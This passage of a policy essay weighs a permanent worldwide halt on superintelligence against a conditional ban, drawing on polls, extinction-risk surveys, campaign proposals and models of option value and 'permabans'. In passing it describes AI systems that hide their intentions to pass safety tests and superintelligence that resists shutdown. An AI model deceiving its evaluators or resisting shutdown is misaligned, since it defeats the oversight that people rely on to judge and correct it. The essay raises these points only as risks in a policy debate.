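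We let rescuers endanger bystanders to some extent. Speeding ambulances sometimes kill pedestrians, and we accept this partly because almost any of us might need an ambulance one day. Imposing the risks of superintelligence would be fair in the same way only if nearly everyone shared its benefits. Even then, the danger would be far greater, because superintelligence could kill everyone.

Writers on geoengineering have discussed whether people in danger may act despite others' refusal. The Oxford Principles, a widely known set of ethical standards for geoengineering, call for the prior informed consent of all affected communities. The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* says that a coalition that went ahead without a global consensus would be acting unethically by those principles. That would presumably hold even if its members were losing their coasts to the sea. Pacaol and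 Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, reply that others may override a refusal by the main contributors to the emissions behind the crisis. This argument doesn't help the man with motor neurone disease, because the people who refuse superintelligence didn't cause his illness. A poor country might have a better claim against rich countries that helped keep it poor.

A permanent halt would also bind people who haven't been born, and nobody can ask them. If the 10¹⁴ future people on Earth that Newberry estimates could vote, the living would have about one vote in 12,000. But we can't settle the choice by imagining their votes, because who they are depends on what we choose and how it turns out. People born after a successful launch would probably be glad of it, a failed launch would leave nobody to object, and the different people born under a halt would probably be glad of the halt.

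We can still compare halting AI with launching a superintelligence by how much each would leave for later people to decide. Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation could bind the next, and suggested that every law should lapse after 19 years. By that standard, a halt that nobody could repeal would wrong our descendants. But a launch could lead to extinction, which would leave them no choices, or to a superintelligence that governed the world and might be as hard to remove as the halt. A halt that later generations could repeal would impose much less on them than a launch would.

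### What people say they want

The most useful poll for this question is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), because it includes "never" as an answer. In September and October 2025, the firm surveyed 2,000 American adults about "superhuman AI", which it defined in nearly the same way as superintelligence, and told them about both the hopes and the fears. It found that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and about another third wanted to wait until it was safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute, which published the poll results, also organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

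Support for "never" was lower, at 17%, when the question was about "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems as good as skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks. For this kind of AI, 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety. A permanent halt would stop both kinds of AI, so 17% may be the better estimate of support for a halt.

Bryson Gillette also asked people to rate reasons for and against building superhuman AI. The possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to build it according to 66%, and 58% said that ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to build it. At least 24% must have said both. But people rated each reason separately, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would accept a risk of extinction to end disease, aging and death. About 23% called extinction a bad reason not to build it, though some of them may have misread the question.

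In polls from 2026, support for stopping varies widely with the wording. In September, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported a temporary pause on advanced AI combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and 25% opposed it. That is the strongest evidence of public support for a permanent ban in any of these polls. But people who wanted only the pause had to accept the ban to support it, and the bill's definition of superintelligence includes resisting human attempts to shut it down, which few people would want.

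In the same month, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and most wanted to slow it down. The two results are compatible, since someone can want to keep AI without ever wanting superintelligence.

Three months earlier, the AI Policy Institute had asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). They preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban, by 66% to 21%. The ban would last only until research proved the systems safe, so a permanent one would probably have done worse. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Americans seem to much prefer a conditional ban to a permanent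 halt.

In September 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico, using language close to that of the good-enough argument. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45% and 51% in each country thought AI was already advanced enough and that its development should pause. Between 31% and 40% wanted work on more powerful models to continue because of the benefits. In the United States, 48% favored a pause and 31% favored continuing, with 22% unsure, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). However, thinking that AI is advanced enough doesn't imply thinking that human life is good enough.

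Many other polls measure worry. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Associated Press and the research center NORC found 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. None of these pollsters asked what risk of extinction people would accept for a longer or better life.

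The closest figures come from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which asked people how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese respondents, far above their median estimates of the risk, which were 5% and 15%. These answers don't measure willingness to accept a 30% risk, because respondents were asked only about priorities and were offered nothing in return for the danger.

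Such answers also change easily. In a later experiment, the researchers first asked some Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. When these people were then asked about human extinction, their median answer was 9.5%, compared with 20% for people who hadn't first considered the city. A poll on acceptable extinction risk would probably have the same problem.

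### How bad do people think extinction would be?

Public opinion is also relevant to how much worse extinction is than other disasters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most respondents ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these respondents whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who chose the second difference thought extinction uniquely bad, since it would destroy humanity's future as well as kill the remaining 20%.

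Other groups read altered versions. The table shows how many people in each group thought extinction uniquely bad. The samples were 1,251 members of the British public, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. The students saw only two versions.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% | – |
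| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| People die, but any survivors eventually reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

People seem to think first of the victims, and the death of 80% of humanity is already terrible. When the researchers made the deaths less vivid or pointed out what would be lost, more people cared about the future. The increase in the infertility scenario fell just short of statistical significance among Americans, but the other results held in both countries.

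Coleman and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that most people consider extinction bad. In their American and Chinese samples, 66% to 70% said so, and 7% to 9% thought it would be good. They didn't repeat the three-way comparison, so the finding about unique badness still rests on the 2019 paper.

These results give supporters of a halt some support, since people see extinction as far worse than other disasters once they think about the future. But the effect was largest when people were promised a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or sadness. Someone who dreads extinction because it would rule out that future may also regret a permanent halt, if a halted world could never reach it.

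We can learn from public opinion whether companies have permission to build superintelligence, and the polls give no sign that they do. Whether superintelligence would kill everyone is a question of fact, and a majority that expects disaster may be wrong. A majority also can't authorize everything. Wong mentions the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's point that consent can't normally justify slavery. If 90% of adults voted to accept a one-in-ten risk of extinction, they would also be risking the lives of some two billion children who had no vote.

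Many people might not want to make this decision themselves. When a Bryson Gillette survey asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organizations and national regulators, and the companies developing it came fourth.

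## Is "never" better than "not yet"?

In polls, Americans seem to prefer a ban that ends once AI is safe to a permanent one, and so do most people who campaign to stop AI. This is awkward for premise 5 of the good-enough argument, that nothing less protects a civilization as well as a permanent halt does. If a conditional ban kept people just as safe and also let them build superintelligence once they knew how to do it safely, they would have little reason to choose "never".

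### What the campaigners ask for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but they don't want a permanent halt. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they write that humanity should build superintelligence "someday", and that a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans sounds dystopian. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, but it writes in a footnote to its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024) that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential".

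Yudkowsky and Soares want people to use part of a halt to make themselves smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they say the alignment problem doesn't look unsolvable, but they compare today's researchers to the alchemists, who kept believing they had learned to turn lead into gold. Unlike the alchemists, researchers might not get to try again, because one wrong answer about superintelligence could kill everyone. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might be able to tell when they had solved the problem, though even they would need years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this may not work, and want people to explore other approaches too.

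Anyone who wants a halt to preserve human nature will be alarmed by the idea of using it to enhance humans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest shutting down the AI companies first and arguing about enhancement later. That makes sense in an emergency, but it postpones a serious disagreement about what the halt is for.

The draft treaty from the same institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests conditions for lifting a halt. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. The drafters also want strong controls on misuse and a development project that the whole world can monitor. Meeting these conditions might take decades. The drafters concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer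 an agreement that can last much longer, because governments could still end it early.

In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon joined a call for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Under the full text, given in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and until building it has "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it wasn't a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also signed, and titled his post about it *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

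People who want a permanent halt can sign the statement too, because it doesn't commit anyone to lifting the ban once both conditions are met. Among the signatories, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio speaks of advancing safely toward superintelligence, while the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it completely unnecessary. They could campaign together for decades, then disagree about whether to lift the ban once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), endorsed by Pause AI, ControlAI and several trade unions, repeats the two conditions, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

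The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute that organized the 2025 statement, comes closer to proposing a permanent halt. In *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), he says that companies should not train AI to surpass human experts across a wide range of tasks: "Not now, perhaps not ever." He proposes an indefinite limit on the computation used to train any one system, and thinks people can get nearly all the benefits they want from AI below that limit. If some benefit required superhuman AI, he says, humanity could still choose to develop it, carefully and together. Aguirre wrote this when general-purpose AI couldn't outperform top experts in their own fields. AI has since answered mathematical questions open for decades, so a government that adopted his limit today would have to decide whether mathematicians could keep using the systems that answered them.

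Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by popular video makers, calls for a global slowdown, which is less than even a conditional ban. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues that slowing down would do nothing about the danger of extinction, and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide. The Sanders and Casar bill, as Data for Progress described it to voters, would ban superintelligence permanently, which goes further than most of these proposals.

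### Torres's case for never

The philosopher Émile Torres writes in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that "we should implement a permanent ban of all efforts to build ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and says that groups such as Stop AI have argued for the same thing.

One of Torres's reasons is that nobody could ever control such a system. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. An AI that keeps learning and rewriting its own code would need a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that every new version was as safe as the last. Torres sees no reason to think such a device is possible, and concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence, it will eventually annihilate us.

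The comparison with perpetual motion assumes what Torres needs to show, that lasting control of AI is impossible. Physicists have well-tested laws that rule out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a comparable law about AI. We also don't ask for a permanent guarantee of safety from anything else. There is no such guarantee for nuclear weapons, and halting AI wouldn't provide one. If researchers did prove that control was impossible, governments with a conditional ban would have good reason to keep it in place.

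Torres's other reason is the belief that even a controllable superintelligence would end our species, because people like Yudkowsky want to use it to create digital successors who would take our place. In a conversation Torres quotes, Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He added that this isn't the choice we face. He and Soares also write that wiping out humanity would be a grotesque tragedy in its own right.

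No safety test could resolve this objection, since a superintelligence that did exactly what Yudkowsky wanted would still do what Torres fears. But Torres objects to replacing people, and superintelligence could have other uses. If it cured dementia and otherwise left people alone, our species would go on as before. Torres could reply that whoever controlled it might not leave people alone, which is a good reason to worry about who gets to lift a ban.

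### What it is worth to keep the choice

In economics, "option value" is the value of keeping a choice open until you know more. A couple who might want children can sensibly pay extra for a house with a spare room, even if they never use it.

In the earlier example, settling was worth 100, a successful superintelligence 1,000 and extinction 0. Suppose now that building today has a 95% chance of killing everyone. It is then worth only 50 on average, so even someone who maximizes expected value would stop. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that researchers will one day learn to build it safely, and that otherwise they never will. A permanent halt is worth 100. If we ignore the wait, a conditional ban is worth

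0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 100 = 370

A conditional ban is worth at least 100 as long as people lift it only when that is an improvement, because they can always leave it in place. Under the good-enough argument, value above 100 doesn't count, but even its defenders may gain from keeping the option to lift the ban. If a halted world had a 0.7 chance of lasting and a safe superintelligence would make its survival certain, a conditional ban would raise that chance to 0.79.

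The option's value depends on how likely people are to learn something during the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity by thinking hard, long before satellites showed its effects on clocks. If alignment researchers can do something similar, they can make progress without building more capable AI. But if Nick Bostrom is right that they will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, a halt long before that point also prevents much of the research that could justify lifting it.

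In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models how safety tests could guide the decision. At first, the system is equally likely to have any of seven risks of catastrophe, which range from 1% to 99% and average 50%. Its chance of failing a test equals its risk of catastrophe. Leaving aside any improvements between tests, one pass lowers the average from 50% to about 20%, and one fail raises it to about 80%. Three passes in a row lower it to 9%.

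Bostrom concludes that people should choose a policy that responds to evidence rather than a fixed launch date. They would launch early if the system kept passing tests and wait if it kept failing them. Neither a ten-year pause nor a permanent halt allows this. But the policy works only if a dangerous system can't pass the tests by appearing safe, and if the people in charge act on the results.

### When "never" is safer

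So far we have assumed that people lift the ban only when building is safe. The table also shows what happens if they always lift it eventually, and everyone dies if researchers haven't solved the problem. Researchers still have a 30% chance of solving it. In the last column, success is worth only 117, the value of infinite wealth in Charles Jones's model when γ is 2.

| Policy | Success worth 1,000 | Success worth 117 |
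|---|---|---|
| Permanent halt | 100 | 100 |
| Conditional ban, and people lift it only when building is safe | 370 | 105 |
| Conditional ban, and people always lift it | 300 | 35 |

If success is worth 1,000, even the reckless policy is better than never building. If it is worth 117, a permanent halt is better once the overall chance of lifting the ban by mistake is above about 5%. The case for "never" is therefore strongest for people who think life is already nearly as good as it can get and who don't trust their successors. It is also stronger if the safety problem is very unlikely ever to be solved. If that chance is 5% instead of 30%, the reckless policy is worth only 50, even if success is worth 1,000.

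People could lift the ban by mistake or for bad reasons. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and they could agree to end the halt and share the power that superintelligence gave them. The drafters also foresee a harder case, in which leaders suspect that someone is secretly building superintelligence and have to weigh that danger against the danger of ending the agreement and building it themselves. They might end the halt out of fear of a rival, before anyone had shown that superintelligence was safe.

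Proof of safety may also be impossible to get. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett notes that many people fear an AI that would hide its intentions even when examined closely. He doubts that companies could strictly prove a system safe within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without a breakthrough in understanding how AI works inside. If nobody ever can, keeping the option to lift the ban has no benefit and only gives people the chance to make a fatal mistake. This is the best argument for "never", but it depends on how strict the standard is. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will never fall down, but we use bridges because the risk is very small. People could agree to lift the ban once experts put the risk of extinction below one in a million.

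Each generation might also be tempted to gamble on lifting the ban too early. If each 25-year generation had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none did over 10,000 years, or 400 generations, would be about 2%. To keep that chance above 90%, the risk in each generation would have to be below about 1 in 3,800.

A permanent halt doesn't automatically solve this problem, since a later parliament can repeal even a law meant to last for ever. But declaring the halt permanent might help. A recovering alcoholic may find it easier to stay sober if she decides never to drink again. If she decides only to wait until she can handle it, she has to ask herself every evening whether she can. A conditional ban would also give companies a reason to keep their researchers, chips and lobbyists ready for the day it ended.

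Destroying the means of building AI would do more to prevent superintelligence than any treaty wording. MIRI's draft treaty would let existing chips stay in use under inspection, and its drafters admit that a country that broke the agreement might then be able to build superintelligence quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others far more time to intervene. People who later had good reasons to build superintelligence would face the same delay. But even this wouldn't be a permanent halt, since people determined enough to spend a decade rebuilding could still build superintelligence.

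Keeping the option open may also save lives in an emergency. If astronomers found a large comet on course to hit Earth in thirty years, or an engineered plague were spreading faster than anyone could make vaccines, people might rightly accept a risk from superintelligence that they would refuse today. If the halt were impossible to lift, they couldn't make that choice and could die as a result.

### The long reflection

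Some longtermists want humanity to stop and think before it does anything irreversible. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have written about a "long reflection", a period in which people are safe from catastrophe and work out what kind of future they want. Most people would live ordinary lives while philosophers, scientists and anyone else interested argued about it. Barnett counts superintelligence among the projects that would have to wait, and says MacAskill suggested a period of perhaps a million years. For someone who agrees with Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" that safety matters far more than speed, even a delay that long could be worth it.

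A million-year reflection and a permanent halt would look the same to anyone alive today, but the long reflection is supposed to end in a decision. People might decide to fill the galaxy with digital minds or to stay as they are. H.F. would presumably be content if the reflection never ended.

In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea". His main reason was that irreversible change comes from small choices as well as big decisions. Millions of people make choices about work, language, marriage and machines, and within a few decades these add up to changes that nobody could practically undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. Hanson also expected people to get used to a static world of discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong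 consensus, a small group could always block the decision, and the reflection might last for ever.

His point about small choices is less of a problem for a halt to AI. People could still change their customs, laws and other technologies, and governments would have to control only one kind of research. But his point about consensus applies to the 2025 statement. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 30% of Americans said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If "strong public buy-in" meant support from three-quarters of the public, and opinion didn't change, that 30% could keep the ban for ever, even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe.

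Governments could require only a simple majority to lift the ban, but that would override far more people's objections. Requiring a larger majority makes it less likely that people will lift the ban too early but more likely that they will never lift it, so those who want "not yet" have to decide which mistake would be worse.

### How "not yet" turns into "never"

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett sorts past moratoria by what became of them. Scientists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974, and in 2014 the American government paused some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Both pauses ended within a few years. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty in 1963, and the bans on cloning people and on editing genes that children would inherit show no sign of ending.

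Barnett also describes three ways AI development could stop indefinitely. Governments could ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a short pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so heavily that nobody builds anything new. He thinks this is roughly what happened to American nuclear power, whose capacity has barely grown since 1990. Writing in 2023, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance of restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date.

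We can't tell from a handful of cases how likely this is. Scientists could resume work on recombinant DNA because they soon agreed on safety rules, and few people thought the research was wrong in itself. Cloning has stayed illegal partly because many people think it is wrong and few have a strong reason to want it. Some critics think AI is wrong, and companies expect to make trillions from it, so neither precedent fits well.

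Restarting AI development could also look more dangerous the longer people waited. If the price of computation kept halving every two and a half years during a 25-year pause, a company could buy about a thousand times as much for the same money at the end. The first systems after the pause might be far more capable than anything people had experience with. Governments would foresee this, and Barnett expects they might keep extending the pause to avoid it.

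Bostrom calls a pause that becomes permanent in this way a "permaban". In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains how this could happen even if everyone sincerely meant the pause to be temporary. People often give far more weight to what will happen today than to anything later, like someone who wants to swim but can't bring himself to get into the cold water.

Suppose people give anything that happens after today half its normal weight. Launching an AI system brings an immediate danger, which counts as 10, and later benefits, which count as 16. Launching today scores 8 − 10 = −2, so they refuse. Launching next year scores 8 − 5 = 3, so they plan to do that. But next year the danger will again be immediate, and they will put the launch off for another year. They could delay forever while always believing they were about to launch.

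Bostrom adds that this can happen even if nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they may do best to wait a few decades. By then they will be old and may want to launch, but a new group of healthy, middle-aged people will have taken over, with the same reasons to wait.

He thinks competition would probably prevent such endless delay. If one company uses its lead to do extra safety work, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. A tightly enforced worldwide agreement would best protect people from a reckless company, but it also carries the greatest risk of a permaban, because development could not continue anywhere.

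Governments could try to keep a halt from becoming permanent by agreeing that it lapses after, say, twenty years unless they renew it. But a deadlock between two governments would then end the halt, whether or not superintelligence was safe. If the halt continued until they agreed to lift it, a deadlock would prolong it. This second rule is favored by the fact that extinction can't be undone, while people who have waited too long can still change their minds. Bostrom would object that the people who died in the meantime couldn't change theirs.
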